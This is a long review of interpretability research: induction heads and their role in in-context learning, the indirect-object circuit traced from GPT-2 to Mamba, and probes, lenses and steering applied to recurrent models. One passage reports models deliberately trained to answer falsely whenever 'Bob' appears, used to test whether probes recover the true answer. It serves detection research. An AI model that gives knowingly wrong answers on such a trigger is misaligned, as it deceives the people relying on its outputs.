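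The strongest evidence came from ablations. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, because the computation needed grows faster than the size of the model, and offered examples instead. In the 13-billion-weight model, one head that copied random sequences could also follow a translation, attending to the word in the other language whose translation should come next. Another head, given made-up lines of text that each followed one of four patterns, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right pattern. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning the heads account for.

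Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The rival explanation that most worried the researchers was that other combinations of heads could form in the same period and contribute more to in-context learning, since large models have many more heads. That spring, Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings carried over to full-scale transformers. Induction heads did exist in those models, but how much they contributed was still mostly a guess.

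### What it means for two models to share a circuit

The claim that two models have the same circuit can mean several things. Trott lists five ways circuits might correspond, borrowing an approach from neurophysiologists, who compare cells across animals whose brains are wired differently.

- **Function.** The parts do the same job, wherever they are. Trott regards this as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.
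- **Position.** They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway up.
- **Development.** They appear at the same point in training.
- **Relation.** They connect to other parts in the same way, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.
- **Configuration.** They occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott reads earlier studies as showing that induction heads correspond across models in function, development, relation and, roughly, relative position. He suggests that they recur because what they do is so close to what training rewards. A language model has to predict the next token, and an obvious way to do that is to check what followed the same token last time. This function also doesn't depend on a concept that people brought to the model, as a search for nouns or honesty does. Trott counts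 the relation to a previous-token head as true by definition, but this seems hasty, because the relation isn't part of the behavioural definition and the second mechanism in GPT-2 connects its heads differently.

For his own experiment, Trott chose something simpler, heads that attend to the previous token. He calls them 1-back heads, and they are candidates for the first half of an induction circuit. He used Pythia, a series of open models released with saved copies from throughout training. There are nine random seeds for each of the four sizes he studied, which have 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. He ran each model at 16 points in its training on sentences from ten English stories, and gave every head a score:

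R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention from token i that goes to the previous token. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no previous token. In a four-token sentence, a head with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would score 0.8.

In all four sizes, the score of the best 1-back head began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. The average correlation between score histories was 0.99 for different seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher scores.

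The heads' locations varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was generally weaker in later ones. Trott describes 1-back heads as systematic in "when but not where" they appear. A researcher with a new Pythia seed would know when to expect such a head but would have to search for its location.

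Trott acknowledges that he measured where heads attend, but did not test whether the model's predictions depend on them or whether they belong to induction circuits. He also studied simple heads in models that differ only in size and seed. He defends this narrow scope as a lower bound, since a field that hopes to generalize should at least be able to do so in this simple case. In response to the objection that only shared function matters, he argues that two circuits are more convincingly the same if they also develop in similar ways.

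The experiment leaves open whether the timing depends on Pythia's data and training schedule, which all 36 models shared. Olsson and colleagues provide some outside evidence, since induction heads formed only slightly later in their models. Trott also cites studies in which other specialized circuits began to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens. But *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that training on longer contexts delays induction heads. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2022) in which in-context learning depended on features of the data, such as whether items come in clusters, as they do in ordinary language.

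### How much in-context learning depends on them

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that people use "in-context learning" in two senses. The sense they measured is how much better a model predicts late in a text than early in it. The more common sense is few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples ("hot, cold; big, small; tall, ...") and the model continues them. The two seem closely related, and later work often treated evidence about one as evidence about the other.

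Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which other researchers had discovered in 2023. A function vector is a compact summary of a task. To get one for opposites, researchers average the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that contain pairs of opposites. When they add the result to a run with no useful examples, the model often produces opposites anyway.

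To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the example pairs, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They identified induction heads by how the heads attended to repeated random tokens, and took the top 2% of heads on each measure. They did this in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

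Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly separate. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. Yet the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than roughly 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some that carry function vectors. Earlier ablation studies found that few-shot accuracy fell without induction heads, but they hadn't controlled for this.

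Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations on 19 tasks, this time leaving in place any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it a great deal, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two types mattered about equally.

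The ranking was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement from the 50th token to the 500th. In models above 345 million weights, induction heads affected this improvement more than function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million weights, neither type had much more effect than random heads. This is odd because small models depended heavily on induction heads in the 2022 ablations, though Yin and Steinhardt did not ablate heads that were both types.

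The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot tasks. They tested on different tasks, but they chose induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, which are much less like the final test. The function vector account also has gaps. Scores for function vector heads were very low in Llama 2, and in one Pythia model adding the vector did not restore most of the lost accuracy. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) makes a similar comparison in models of 0.13 to 1 billion weights. It silences the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer and, separately, the same number of random heads.

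Induction heads may still have mattered earlier in training. In seven Pythia models they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, which is also when Trott's 1-back heads appeared, as the two-head account requires. Few-shot accuracy started to rise then too. Function vector heads emerged only around step 16,000, and many of them started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function vector head become an induction head. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, and propose testing this by removing induction heads during training. If they are right, ablating induction heads in the finished model would miss most of what they contributed.

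Singh and colleagues had raised a different doubt in 2023, about whether in-context learning lasts. They trained transformers on artificial data that a model could get right either by using the examples in the prompt or by memorizing the answers in its weights. In-context learning appeared, then faded as memorization replaced it, while the training loss kept falling. In the Pythia models, by contrast, few-shot accuracy rose throughout training. Fading may therefore depend on how easily a model can memorize its data, but the experiment still shows that a mechanism present midway through training need not be important at the end.

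None of this work overturned the account of how the circuit operates. Its exact location was never likely to be the same across models, and in Trott's experiment even the layer of the simpler 1-back heads changed with the seed. Researchers did revise their view of the circuit's importance, partly because that view relied on an inference, weak from the start, from one meaning of in-context learning to the other. The rest of the revision reflects a real difference between small and large models, which Yin and Steinhardt take as evidence against strong forms of universality. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was already marked as the least secure in the 2022 table.

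### What H3 and Based took from the finding

Potts writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, such as H3 and Based. If so, a finding about transformers helped researchers design architectures meant to replace transformers' attention layers.

H3 is directly linked to the work on induction heads. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state-space models did worse than transformers on language, using two artificial tasks inspired by Olsson and colleagues' work. In the first, called Induction Head, a marker appears among random letters and again at the end, and the model has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to give the number that goes with "a". Fu and colleagues justified these tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues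 for the view that such abilities account for most of transformers' in-context learning, but left out Olsson and colleagues' doubts about large models.

Attention solved both tasks perfectly. Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the Induction Head task, where guessing would give 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the text. They built the H3 layer to supply both:

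output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift component stores the last few tokens, and the diagonal component can store information for the rest of the text. Suppose the input contains the pair "a 3". When the model reaches "3", the shift component still holds "a", and the inner multiplication passes "3" to the diagonal component. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication outputs the stored "3". H3 scored 100% on the Induction Head task and 99.8% on associative recall.

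The layer clearly resembles an induction circuit, since both use a shift of one place to connect an item to the one just before it. But Fu and colleagues credit the layer's form to linear attention, an approximation of ordinary attention that needs less computation. They say they took the tasks from the interpretability work.

The recall tasks partly predicted performance on real text. On a collection of web pages, perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, was 20.6 for a transformer, 21.0 for H3, and 24.0 and 24.9 for the two older designs. H3 with two attention layers added beat the transformer, at 19.6. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the recall tasks by itself, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. H3's design seems to add little once a model has some attention.

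The tests were also too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that designs that passed the tests were still poor at recalling word pairs from earlier in real text. Only 6.4% of tokens required such recall, but they accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the other designs. On those tokens, H3's perplexity was 6.75, against 2.16 for a slightly smaller attention model. The old tests had one question per text and a tiny vocabulary, so the team devised a harder version with several questions per text.

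*Zoology* also reports that designers adopted associative recall as a test because Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues had linked it to in-context learning. The task itself is much older, with roots in work on memory from 1969, so the discovery of induction heads gave designers a reason to take an existing test seriously. That reason has since weakened, at least for few-shot learning, but the test no longer depends on it because Arora and colleagues directly measured how much recall matters for predicting text.

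This second round produced Based, which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. Based combines linear attention over the whole text with exact attention over a sliding window of about 64 tokens. They suspected that linear attention was too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens and that the small window would compensate. Based is not strictly a state-space model, though it also has a fixed-size memory. The paper's main text cites Olsson and colleagues on attention's ability to recall but doesn't discuss induction heads, so Potts's claim holds for Based only indirectly, through the recall tests.

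Based beat Mamba, a state-space model, by an average of 6.22 percentage points on tasks that depend on recall. Researchers have since found induction-like circuits in Mamba. Based was still far behind a transformer on some of these tasks. At about 1.3 billion weights, Based scored 24.4% on extracting facts from one set of documents, Mamba 12.9% and the transformer 73.2%. A proof in the same paper helps explain the gap by showing that a recurrent model needs a memory that grows with the length of the text to recall everything exactly. These designs run efficiently because their memory is small and fixed.

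## A circuit for completing names, from GPT-2 to Mamba

An induction circuit needs only two kinds of attention head. The best-known larger circuit has seven kinds, including induction heads, and GPT-2 small uses it to work out which of two people a sentence should mention next. Researchers have since looked for the same circuit in a larger GPT-2, in the Pythia models and in Mamba, which has no attention heads. Their results show fairly precisely which parts of the detailed finding in GPT-2 small apply to other models.

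### The task and the measure

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which has already appeared twice. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

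A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The main measure in this research is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and each extra point multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of sentences.

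### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does something similar with 26 of its 144 heads.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a technique they introduced. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they ran the normal sentence again, replaced one head's output with its output from the copy, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final logits or another head's queries. If the logit difference fell sharply, that connection mattered. After finding the heads that act directly on the output, they searched for the heads that influence those, and continued back towards the input.

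| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", match that copied information and also pass on the position of the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Bring this information to the end of the sentence, which makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
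| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues checked many of these roles separately. To test whether name movers copy names, they fed names directly through the heads' weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name was repeated and where it first appeared, and that the position matters more.

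In this circuit, the output of the induction heads marks where "John" first appeared, whereas in earlier work induction heads predicted the next token of a repeated sequence. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this. A researcher who knew only the standard description of induction heads would have misjudged their role here.

### How complete the account was

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the circuit works alone. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

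This test was too easy. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. But the backup heads do matter in some conditions. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the backup heads took over, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The team guessed that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

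They therefore added a stricter test. If the circuit C includes everything that the model M uses for the task, then removing the same set of heads K from both should have the same effect. With F as the average logit difference, the gap to measure is:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The gap was small when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or one whole group at a time. But when they searched for the sets that made it largest, it reached 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them. They also left the feed-forward layers out of the circuit, although the model could not do the task when they removed all but the first.

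The account did predict that a second "Mary" would mislead the model, since the circuit is supposed to depend on detecting that "John" occurs twice. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Mentioning John again instead did not increase errors. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

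So the account was incomplete on the model it described, and newer models had nothing to do with that.

### A larger GPT-2 and a second task

A circuit for one kind of sentence would be of little use if every task had its own circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether tasks share components in GPT-2 medium, which has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and suspected that its behaviour was more complex, but Merullo and colleagues found all the components of the original circuit in it, in different places.

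Negative name mover heads behave differently in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, they attend to both names and make the model's answer worse. GPT-2 medium has one such head, which attends only to the second mention of the subject and helps the model answer correctly by lowering that name's logit. In path patching, this head was the most important one for the logit difference.

The second task was to name the colour of an object. The prompt lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Merullo and colleagues counted 32 heads across the two circuits, of which 25 were in both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and this determines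 what the mover heads copy. The repetition leads the mover heads away from the wrong name in the first task, while in the colour task a different set of heads, called content gatherers, leads them towards the right colour.

Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. For comparison, they examined how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit were also in the circuit for names, so an overlap as high as 25 out of 32 doesn't occur between every pair of tasks.

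The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads, and the negative mover, to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. They needed to know the right answer to do this, so the higher accuracy isn't a real improvement to the model. The change in later layers is better evidence, because the mover heads there paid less attention to the wrong colours after the intervention. The account of GPT-2 small had correctly predicted this effect in a larger model doing another task, although the two models belong to the same family.

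### Pythia: the same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether a circuit stays the same as a model trains. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using copies saved during training on 300 billion tokens. The smallest model never learned the name task.

Tracing circuits by hand in so many copies would have taken far too long, so Tigges and colleagues used a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much each connection matters. Unlike ordinary patching, it doesn't need more runs for larger models. They then used path patching to check that the heads it found played the expected roles.

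Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of every size that learned the task, just before or as the models became able to do it. But the heads that filled this role changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, though the model could still do the task because other heads compensated. A label given to that head at 20 billion tokens would therefore have been wrong after about 30 billion, even though the model was the same one and its architecture had not changed.

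To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues split it into three steps: detecting the repetition, inhibiting attention to the subject, and moving the name to the output. For each step, they measured the effect of removing the heads of the expected type as a share of the effect of removing every head that could contribute. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, the share stayed stable for the rest of training, and it was also high in the larger models.

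This is good evidence that the known algorithm persists, but it doesn't show that the models use nothing else. When the share is 50%, half of a step's effect comes from heads that fit none of the expected types. The models also differed in which heads they used. The larger ones used duplicate token heads, but the 160-million-weight model didn't. Heads that lower the logits of repeated names helped in Pythia, as the negative mover did in GPT-2 medium, but did harm in GPT-2 small. Larger models also tended to use more heads for the same job.

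As in Trott's experiment, the agreement may be specific to the Pythia family, which Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. They chose tasks simple enough for small models and expect that there might be less agreement on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

### Chinchilla: the cost of a larger model

All these models were small even when the studies appeared. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and 5,120 attention heads. They tested whether the methods work at that size, but did not look for the name circuit.

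Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because smaller models in the Chinchilla family can't do them. On a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter model picked the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model got 26%, about what guessing would give. They studied only how Chinchilla gets from the answer's text to the letter A, B, C or D, not how it knows the answer.

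The existing techniques worked. The team identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter's logit. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Other heads, called content gatherers, supply information about the right answer. Merullo and colleagues borrowed that name for the heads in their colour task because the role looked similar.

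The team had less success in explaining what information the correct letter heads use. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. These dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second". But when the labels were changed from A, B, C and D to random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which suggests that the heads don't rely on list position alone.

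Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this drop, and Lieberum and colleagues call their own explanation partial. But the compressed heads worked about as well as before when the team changed the punctuation between answers or removed the introductory sentence. Chinchilla itself did badly with numbers as labels, so that test is little evidence for or against the explanation. The study's weakness lies more in its rough description of what the components use ("place in a list") than in which components it found. Lieberum and colleagues also explained only the last part of the circuit in any detail.

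The criticism about effort is harder to answer. In a post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Nanda, a co-author of the paper but not a main contributor, called the project a "many month manual slog" and the trouble with computing infrastructure massive. He guessed that such circuits are messy in models of every size, and concluded that researchers may as well study small ones, where experiments are much faster. That is reasonable if small and large models work alike, but researchers can't use this task to check, because the smaller Chinchilla models can't do it. Automated tools like the one Tigges and colleagues used make it easier to find components, though people still have to work out what the components do.

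### Mamba: the same task without attention

Mamba came out in 2023, after most of these techniques. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used it to test whether the techniques would work on an architecture they weren't designed for. The study used a version with 370 million weights and 48 layers, which got about 96% of the test sentences right.

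Information moves between positions in a Mamba layer in two ways. First, a convolution mixes the input at each position with the inputs at the positions just before it. Then a state-space model updates a running summary of the text:

h_t = A_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t + D·x_t

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_t is the summary and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old summary to keep, B_t what to add and C_t what to read from the summary, and all three depend on the current input. The model has no attention head to retrieve "Mary" from an earlier position, so the name must already be in the summary when the model predicts it.

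Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used sentences with three names because they found that sentences with two were too simple and gave misleading results. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the next sentence begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas".

They ran three main tests to find the layers that matter:

- They changed one name so that the right answer changed, and saved the activations. They then ran the original sentence and patched in the altered input to one layer at one position. The logit difference changed most for layers 0 and 39. (Numbering starts at 0, so layer 39 is the fortieth.)
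- They set each layer's output to zero in turn. Layers 0 and 39 were again essential.
- They patched the input to every layer's convolution, so that no layer could pass on information about the original names from one position to another. Then they restored the layers one by one, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they restored. Layer 0 was unnecessary in 82% of cases, so it probably processes each word in place.

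Layer 39 is therefore a bottleneck, where information about the names moves to the end of the sentence. Its output matters little except at the last position. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cut its connections from all other positions in a reduced version of the model, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Despite this bottleneck, they could remove about half of the full model's layers with little effect on accuracy, and the same was true of GPT-2 small. So a model can be robust to deleted layers, as Hendrycks and Hiscott emphasize, and still be unable to work without a particular one.

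Inside layer 39, each name enters the running summary one position late because that layer's own convolution, rather than an earlier layer, shifts it forward. The convolution has separate weights for the current position and for each earlier one, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could patch each position's contribution separately. At the word after a name, the contribution that mattered came from the previous position.

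They used this to control the answer. For each name, they averaged the input to the state-space model at the position after the name, over 50 to 100 sentences. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model rank the new name above the old one more than 95% of the time. An average taken from the first name in the sentence also worked for the second or third. It worked much less well for the names in the later clause, which repeat earlier ones. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name differently when it occurs again. This may be Mamba's counterpart to the duplicate token heads, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out which layer does this or how.

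The researchers also could not explain why layer 39 shifts the names by one position. Previous-token heads in a transformer also move information by one position, and *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba's induction mechanism resembles the transformer's, with slight differences. The shift in layer 39 may be part of a similar mechanism. It is unclear why layer 15 was necessary in every case, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a name. Edge attribution patching identified the important connections in Mamba but did not explain what they do.

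### What carried over

The task carried over most easily, although Mamba needed a harder version. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls it a standardized benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it on GPT-2 small. Patching also carried over, both to a model with thousands of attention heads and to Mamba, which has none. For Mamba, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso only had to choose new places to intervene, such as the convolution.

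The algorithm, which detects the repeated name, inhibits attention to it and copies the other name, carried over in part. It describes GPT-2 medium and the larger Pythia models well. There is evidence that Mamba distinguishes repeated names and brings names to the last position, but nobody has found the step that rules out the wrong ones. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads do this by changing the queries of the name movers. If Mamba has such a step, it must work differently, because Mamba moves names with a convolution and a running summary instead of attention.

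The particular heads and layers did not carry over. Layer 39 matters in one Mamba model, and the 26 heads belong to GPT-2 small. Researchers now use those heads mainly as an answer key for testing new interpretability tools, but this is becoming harder because an AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may simply remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of the circuit by GPT-5, including head numbers, that credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

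## Transformer tools applied to recurrent, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

The Mamba result showed that patching worked for one task on one small model. Developers have since released language models that mix attention with recurrence, use only part of their weights for each token, or generate many tokens at once. Each of these designs breaks an assumption behind some interpretability tool.

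| Design | Difference from a standard transformer | Assumption that fails | Tool affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (Mamba, RWKV) | A running state of fixed size replaces attention | Information moves between two positions over a link that researchers can cut | Attention knock-out |
| Mixture of experts | A router picks a few small networks for each token | A change in one place leaves the later path alone | Patching, and gradient estimates of it |
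| Hybrid | A few attention layers sit among many recurrent ones | Each kind of layer does a separate job | Ablating one kind of layer |
| Diffusion | The model fills in many positions together and revises them | The answer is the next token | Logit difference |
| Latent reasoning | Vectors, not words, pass between reasoning steps | People can read the steps | Reading the model's written reasoning |

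In both the transformers and the recurrent models discussed here, each layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes on the sum, which researchers call the residual stream. A tool that needs only the residual stream should work on either design.

### Steering, lenses and probes in recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three such tools on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent design based on a simplified form of attention. They left out a third model, StripedHyena, because it has some ordinary attention layers.

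Paulo and colleagues began with steering, in which researchers add a direction for some trait to a model's activations, as in representation engineering. They tested seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour being tested. One question, for example, asked whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang. The team took the direction, or steering vector, from the residual stream at the answer letter, multiplied it by a number between −3 and 3, and measured how much adding it changed the probability of the behaviour.

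The fairest comparison was between Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text and given the same chat training. Even at the layer where it had the largest effect, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it did almost nothing for sycophancy and refusal in either model. RWKV-v5 7b also responded less than the transformer Llama-2-7b-chat on some behaviours, but it responded more steadily than Llama, where a larger steering multiplier didn't always produce a larger change.

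Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because everything the model remembers has to fit into a small state. Steering the state directly worked, but steering both the state and the residual stream was only slightly better than steering one of them, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. Steering the state has a practical advantage, though the evidence is only a handful of sample stories. A single addition just before the reply was enough to make RWKV tell a story about dogs in French, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector at every token.

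The second tool was the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The older logit lens applies the model's last step, a rescaling and an output matrix W_U, directly to h_ℓ, the residual stream at layer ℓ. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned separately for each layer:

logit lens: LayerNorm[h_ℓ]·W_U

tuned lens: LayerNorm[A_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ]·W_U

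In three sizes of Mamba and in RWKV-v4 3b, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. Its predictions were worse on Mamba than on the other models at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect this is because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out, so its early layers decode to the current token instead of the next one. If so, recurrence isn't the cause, since GPT-2, a transformer, also shares its matrices.

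For the third test, they trained models to answer incorrectly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions, to see whether the probes could still find the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. Each score below is the chance, averaged over eleven tasks, that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

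| Probe | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search (needs no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering (needs no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 |

For the pairs of opposite answers, the paper's summary lists a score of 0.52 for BTLM, but its task-by-task scores average 0.71. The probes did slightly better on Mamba than on BTLM, while a detector meant to flag Bob prompts did slightly worse, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM. On modular addition and squaring, the probes were close to chance in both models. The modular addition result is weak evidence about the probes, because the models could hardly do the task even in Alice's prompts. Contrast-consistent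 search also fell to 0.54 in both models when its training data mixed Alice and Bob prompts.

The tools worked about as well on a recurrent model as on a similar transformer, and failed in the same places. But the comparison used only one closely matched pair of models, so the small differences could easily be due to something other than recurrence. Paulo and colleagues also didn't try circuit analysis, which depends much more on how a model moves information.

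### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

Patching studies of GPT models had found two places that matter when a model completes a fact such as "Michael Jordan professionally played": the early and middle layers at the last token of the name, and the late layers at the end of the prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) looked for the same pattern in Mamba-2.8b and compared it with Pythia-2.8b.

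They ran the model on the prompt about Jordan and on a copy about Pelé, then patched single activations from the first run into the second. Their measure was the share of the right answer's lost probability that a patch restored:

indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Here p is the probability of "basketball". Across 400 facts, the effect was large in the same two places as in GPT. The late effect was expected, because a patch there restores most of the original computation, so the early effect is the main evidence of similarity. The match was worse inside the layers. In Pythia, the outputs of the feed-forward layers matter at the name but not at the end of the prompt, and no part of Mamba's layers specialized in this way.

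Sen Sharma and colleagues then tried ROME, a technique that changes one fact by slightly altering one weight matrix. In transformers it edits a feed-forward matrix, which Mamba doesn't have, so they edited each of the three main matrices in a Mamba layer, using 2,000 invented facts. An edit scored well if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, still did so when the question was reworded, and didn't apply the new answer to similar subjects. All three matrices worked over a range of early and middle layers, and the output matrix worked best. This doesn't prove that the facts are stored there. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that, in earlier work on transformers, the places identified by patching weren't always the best ones to edit.

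Attention knock-out transferred worst. In a transformer, researchers can block only the attention from one chosen token to another. In Mamba, a nonlinear function sits between the convolution and the running summary, which makes it hard to subtract one token's contribution cleanly. Sen Sharma and colleagues could only replace a token's input with an average, which hides the token from all later positions. The results resembled those for GPT but couldn't show that the last position has a special role, because the block also affected the positions in between.

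They speculate that reading from left to right causes the shared pattern, because a model can't recognize a name before its last token and needs the associated facts soon afterwards. They therefore expect future left-to-right architectures to handle facts in a similar way. This claim is more useful than a list of layers because tests on a new architecture could prove it wrong.

### Why patching is harder with experts

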